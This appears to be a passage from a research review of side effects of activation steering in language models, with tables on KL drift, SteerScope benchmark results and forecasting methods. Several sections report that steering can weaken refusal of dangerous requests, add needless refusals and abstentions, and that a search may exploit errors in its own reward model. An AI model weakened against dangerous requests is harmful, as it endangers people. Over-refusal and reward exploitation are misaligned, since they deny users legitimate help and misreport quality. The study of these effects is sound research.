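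*CANS* is designed to keep outputs on neutral text the same while letting answers to target prompts change freely. Minimally Invasive Steering (Entesari et al.) limits drift on the steered prompt itself. For each prompt, it learns a separate vector for every token position in the answer and adds it just before the output layer. It samples a batch of answers, scores them with a reward model and adjusts the vectors to make high-scoring answers more likely. A Fisher penalty discourages changes that would move the output probabilities a lot. After several rounds, the method returns the best answer found.

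Entesari and colleagues measured the resulting drift on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The KL in the table is summed over each answer and measured on text that the unsteered model wrote.

| Penalty during steering | Reward | Length of the vectors | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher cost | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 nats |
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 nats |
| Direct estimate of KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 nats |
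| Vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 nats |

Without a penalty, the vectors were 40% longer than with the Fisher cost. If KL grew with the square of their length, it would have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 3.4. The Fisher cost therefore seems to have not only shortened the vectors but also turned them towards directions that cause less drift. Penalizing length kept the model by far the closest to its reference but gave the lowest reward, below the 8.89 that best-of-256 sampling achieved without steering.

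With the Fisher cost, the KL was still 47.5 nats, which is large. Answers had at most 512 tokens, so the average is at least 0.09 nats per token, more than 30 times the budgets that Sadeghi and Becker used on neutral sentences. The method is "minimally invasive" only compared with other ways of pursuing the same reward. The experiments don't test general capability. The reward model that guided the search also scored the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors.

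An earlier method, KL-then-steer, changes the model instead of the steering vector. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned a model so that, with the vector switched on, its outputs on harmless requests stayed close to those of the original unsteered model. They then used the same vector to steer the fine-tuned model. This method requires training, which much of the later work on steering is meant to avoid.

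### Measuring the losses directly

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering directly instead of using drift as a substitute. They used their test suite, SteerScope, which has 15 metrics, to compare 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Four of the methods were prompting or fine-tuning baselines.

Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. Eleven of the other metrics measured side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks and needless refusals. Yang and colleagues expressed each loss as a share of the metric's range, then averaged the eleven shares.

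Side effects generally grew with steering strength, as did the effect on the concept. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns a steering direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average losses of 11% and 12% of the metrics' ranges, respectively.

The main baseline was a short instruction, written by a language model for each concept and placed before the user's request. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this baseline without causing more side effects. To check whether this result depended on weighting the eleven metrics equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. The result held in more than 99.8% of them. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, it held in 89% of weightings for the smaller model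 and 92% for the larger.

Prompting was therefore the best choice for the strength of effect it achieved, though some steering methods could push the concept further. Some side effects were hard to avoid because the instructions asked the model to mention the concept even when it seemed out of place, which inevitably makes answers about other topics less relevant. Steering for safety has less of this problem. *CANS* and Minimally Invasive Steering were not among the 23 methods, so it is unknown whether a drift penalty would be enough to beat a prompt.

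SteerScope also tested whether the effects carried over from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for the smaller model on scales from 0 to 2, with English first and then the average of the other four languages. DiffMean is the plain mean difference, and HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a vector from a description of the concept.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
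|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.34, 0.72 | 0.16, 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

The intended effect of HyperSteer and DiffMean was the same in other languages, but the damage to relevance and fluency was roughly twice as large or more. Measuring drift only on English Wikipedia could miss the extra damage.

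These scores come from an imperfect judge. In earlier tests, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as human raters agreed with one another (0.57), so small differences between methods mean little.

Yang and colleagues did not measure KL, so their results can't show whether the methods with the most side effects also moved the model furthest from the base model. They did find that weak steering sometimes raised the smaller model's MMLU score, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or pushed the score below its unsteered level. When steering is weak enough, a vector and its reverse cause almost the same KL, so KL could not have distinguished the helpful direction from the harmful one.

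### Forecasting side effects

If side effects follow a pattern, developers might be able to predict them without testing every combination of vector and behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns among 67 behaviours, including conciseness, thoroughness and the detection of harmful intent. The study used Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-7B.

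They built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and kept those that reliably changed that behaviour, which left 47 to 52 per model. They then steered with each vector on up to 96 prompts, at five strengths within the range where the text stayed coherent. Another model scored every response from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the whole range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which vectors tended to make the model either more expansive, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse. Many of these changes are differences of style rather than losses of capability, but a user who wanted only a more cautious model might object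 if it also became more long-winded.

Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering vectors predicts little about their side effects, although developers sometimes assume that vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects. The usual similarity measure explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative 23%. One reason is that a similarity score is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot predict both effects when they differ. Steering towards one trait often affects a second trait without the reverse being true. Even when both effects were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. On the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

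The paper's own forecasting method uses only text from the unsteered model. It estimates how steering at one layer would change activations at a later layer, then uses a probe there to predict whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker. It predicted the direction correctly for 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large. This is accurate enough to decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests.

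Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the side effects of steering with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features. Steering with a single feature often disturbs others, though in theory it should be precise. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan used properties such as how crowded the surrounding directions are to predict how consistent each feature's effects would be and how far they would spread. The predictions beat simple baselines, but the most useful properties differed between models. On fresh text, using the predictions to choose features improved both consistency and spread in GPT-2-small, mainly consistency in Pythia-70M and mainly spread in Llama-3.1-8B. The predictions concern changes inside the model, which may or may not affect its performance.

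### Side effects that neutral text misses

KL on neutral text best detects disruption that affects most writing. A vector strong enough to make a model ungrammatical or repetitive will change its predictions on Wikipedia sentences too. The measure is much less sensitive to changes in behaviour that rarely comes up in such sentences.

Refusal is the clearest example. Suppose a vector raises the logit of "Sorry" by 2 in every context. In the middle of a Wikipedia article, the unsteered model might give "Sorry" a probability of one in 100,000. Steering makes it about seven times as likely, but the forward KL is only 0.00004 nats, far below even the smallest budget that Sadeghi and Becker used. On a harmless request that contains an alarming word, the unsteered model might start its reply with "Sorry" 20% of the time. The same vector raises that to 65%, with a forward KL of 0.42 nats. The average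 forward KL over neutral sentences would barely reflect this change.

The opposite failure, a loss of refusals, can go unnoticed in the same way. Ong and colleagues cite several studies in which steering towards harmless compliance or a particular output style weakened a model's refusal of dangerous requests.

Sadeghi and Becker used a vector to steer their three models towards admitting ignorance on factual questions, and compared it with a random vector that produced the same KL on neutral text. On questions where the model had been wrong and unsure, the first vector raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The random vector raised it by 7, 9 and 1. The two vectors therefore had very different effects on these questions despite causing equal drift on neutral text.

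Sadeghi and Becker intended most of that difference. But the vector also made the models decline some questions they had previously answered correctly, raising abstention on those questions by 7 points in Llama, 3 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker found this side effect by checking answers to questions the models could already answer, which tests on neutral sentences don't cover.
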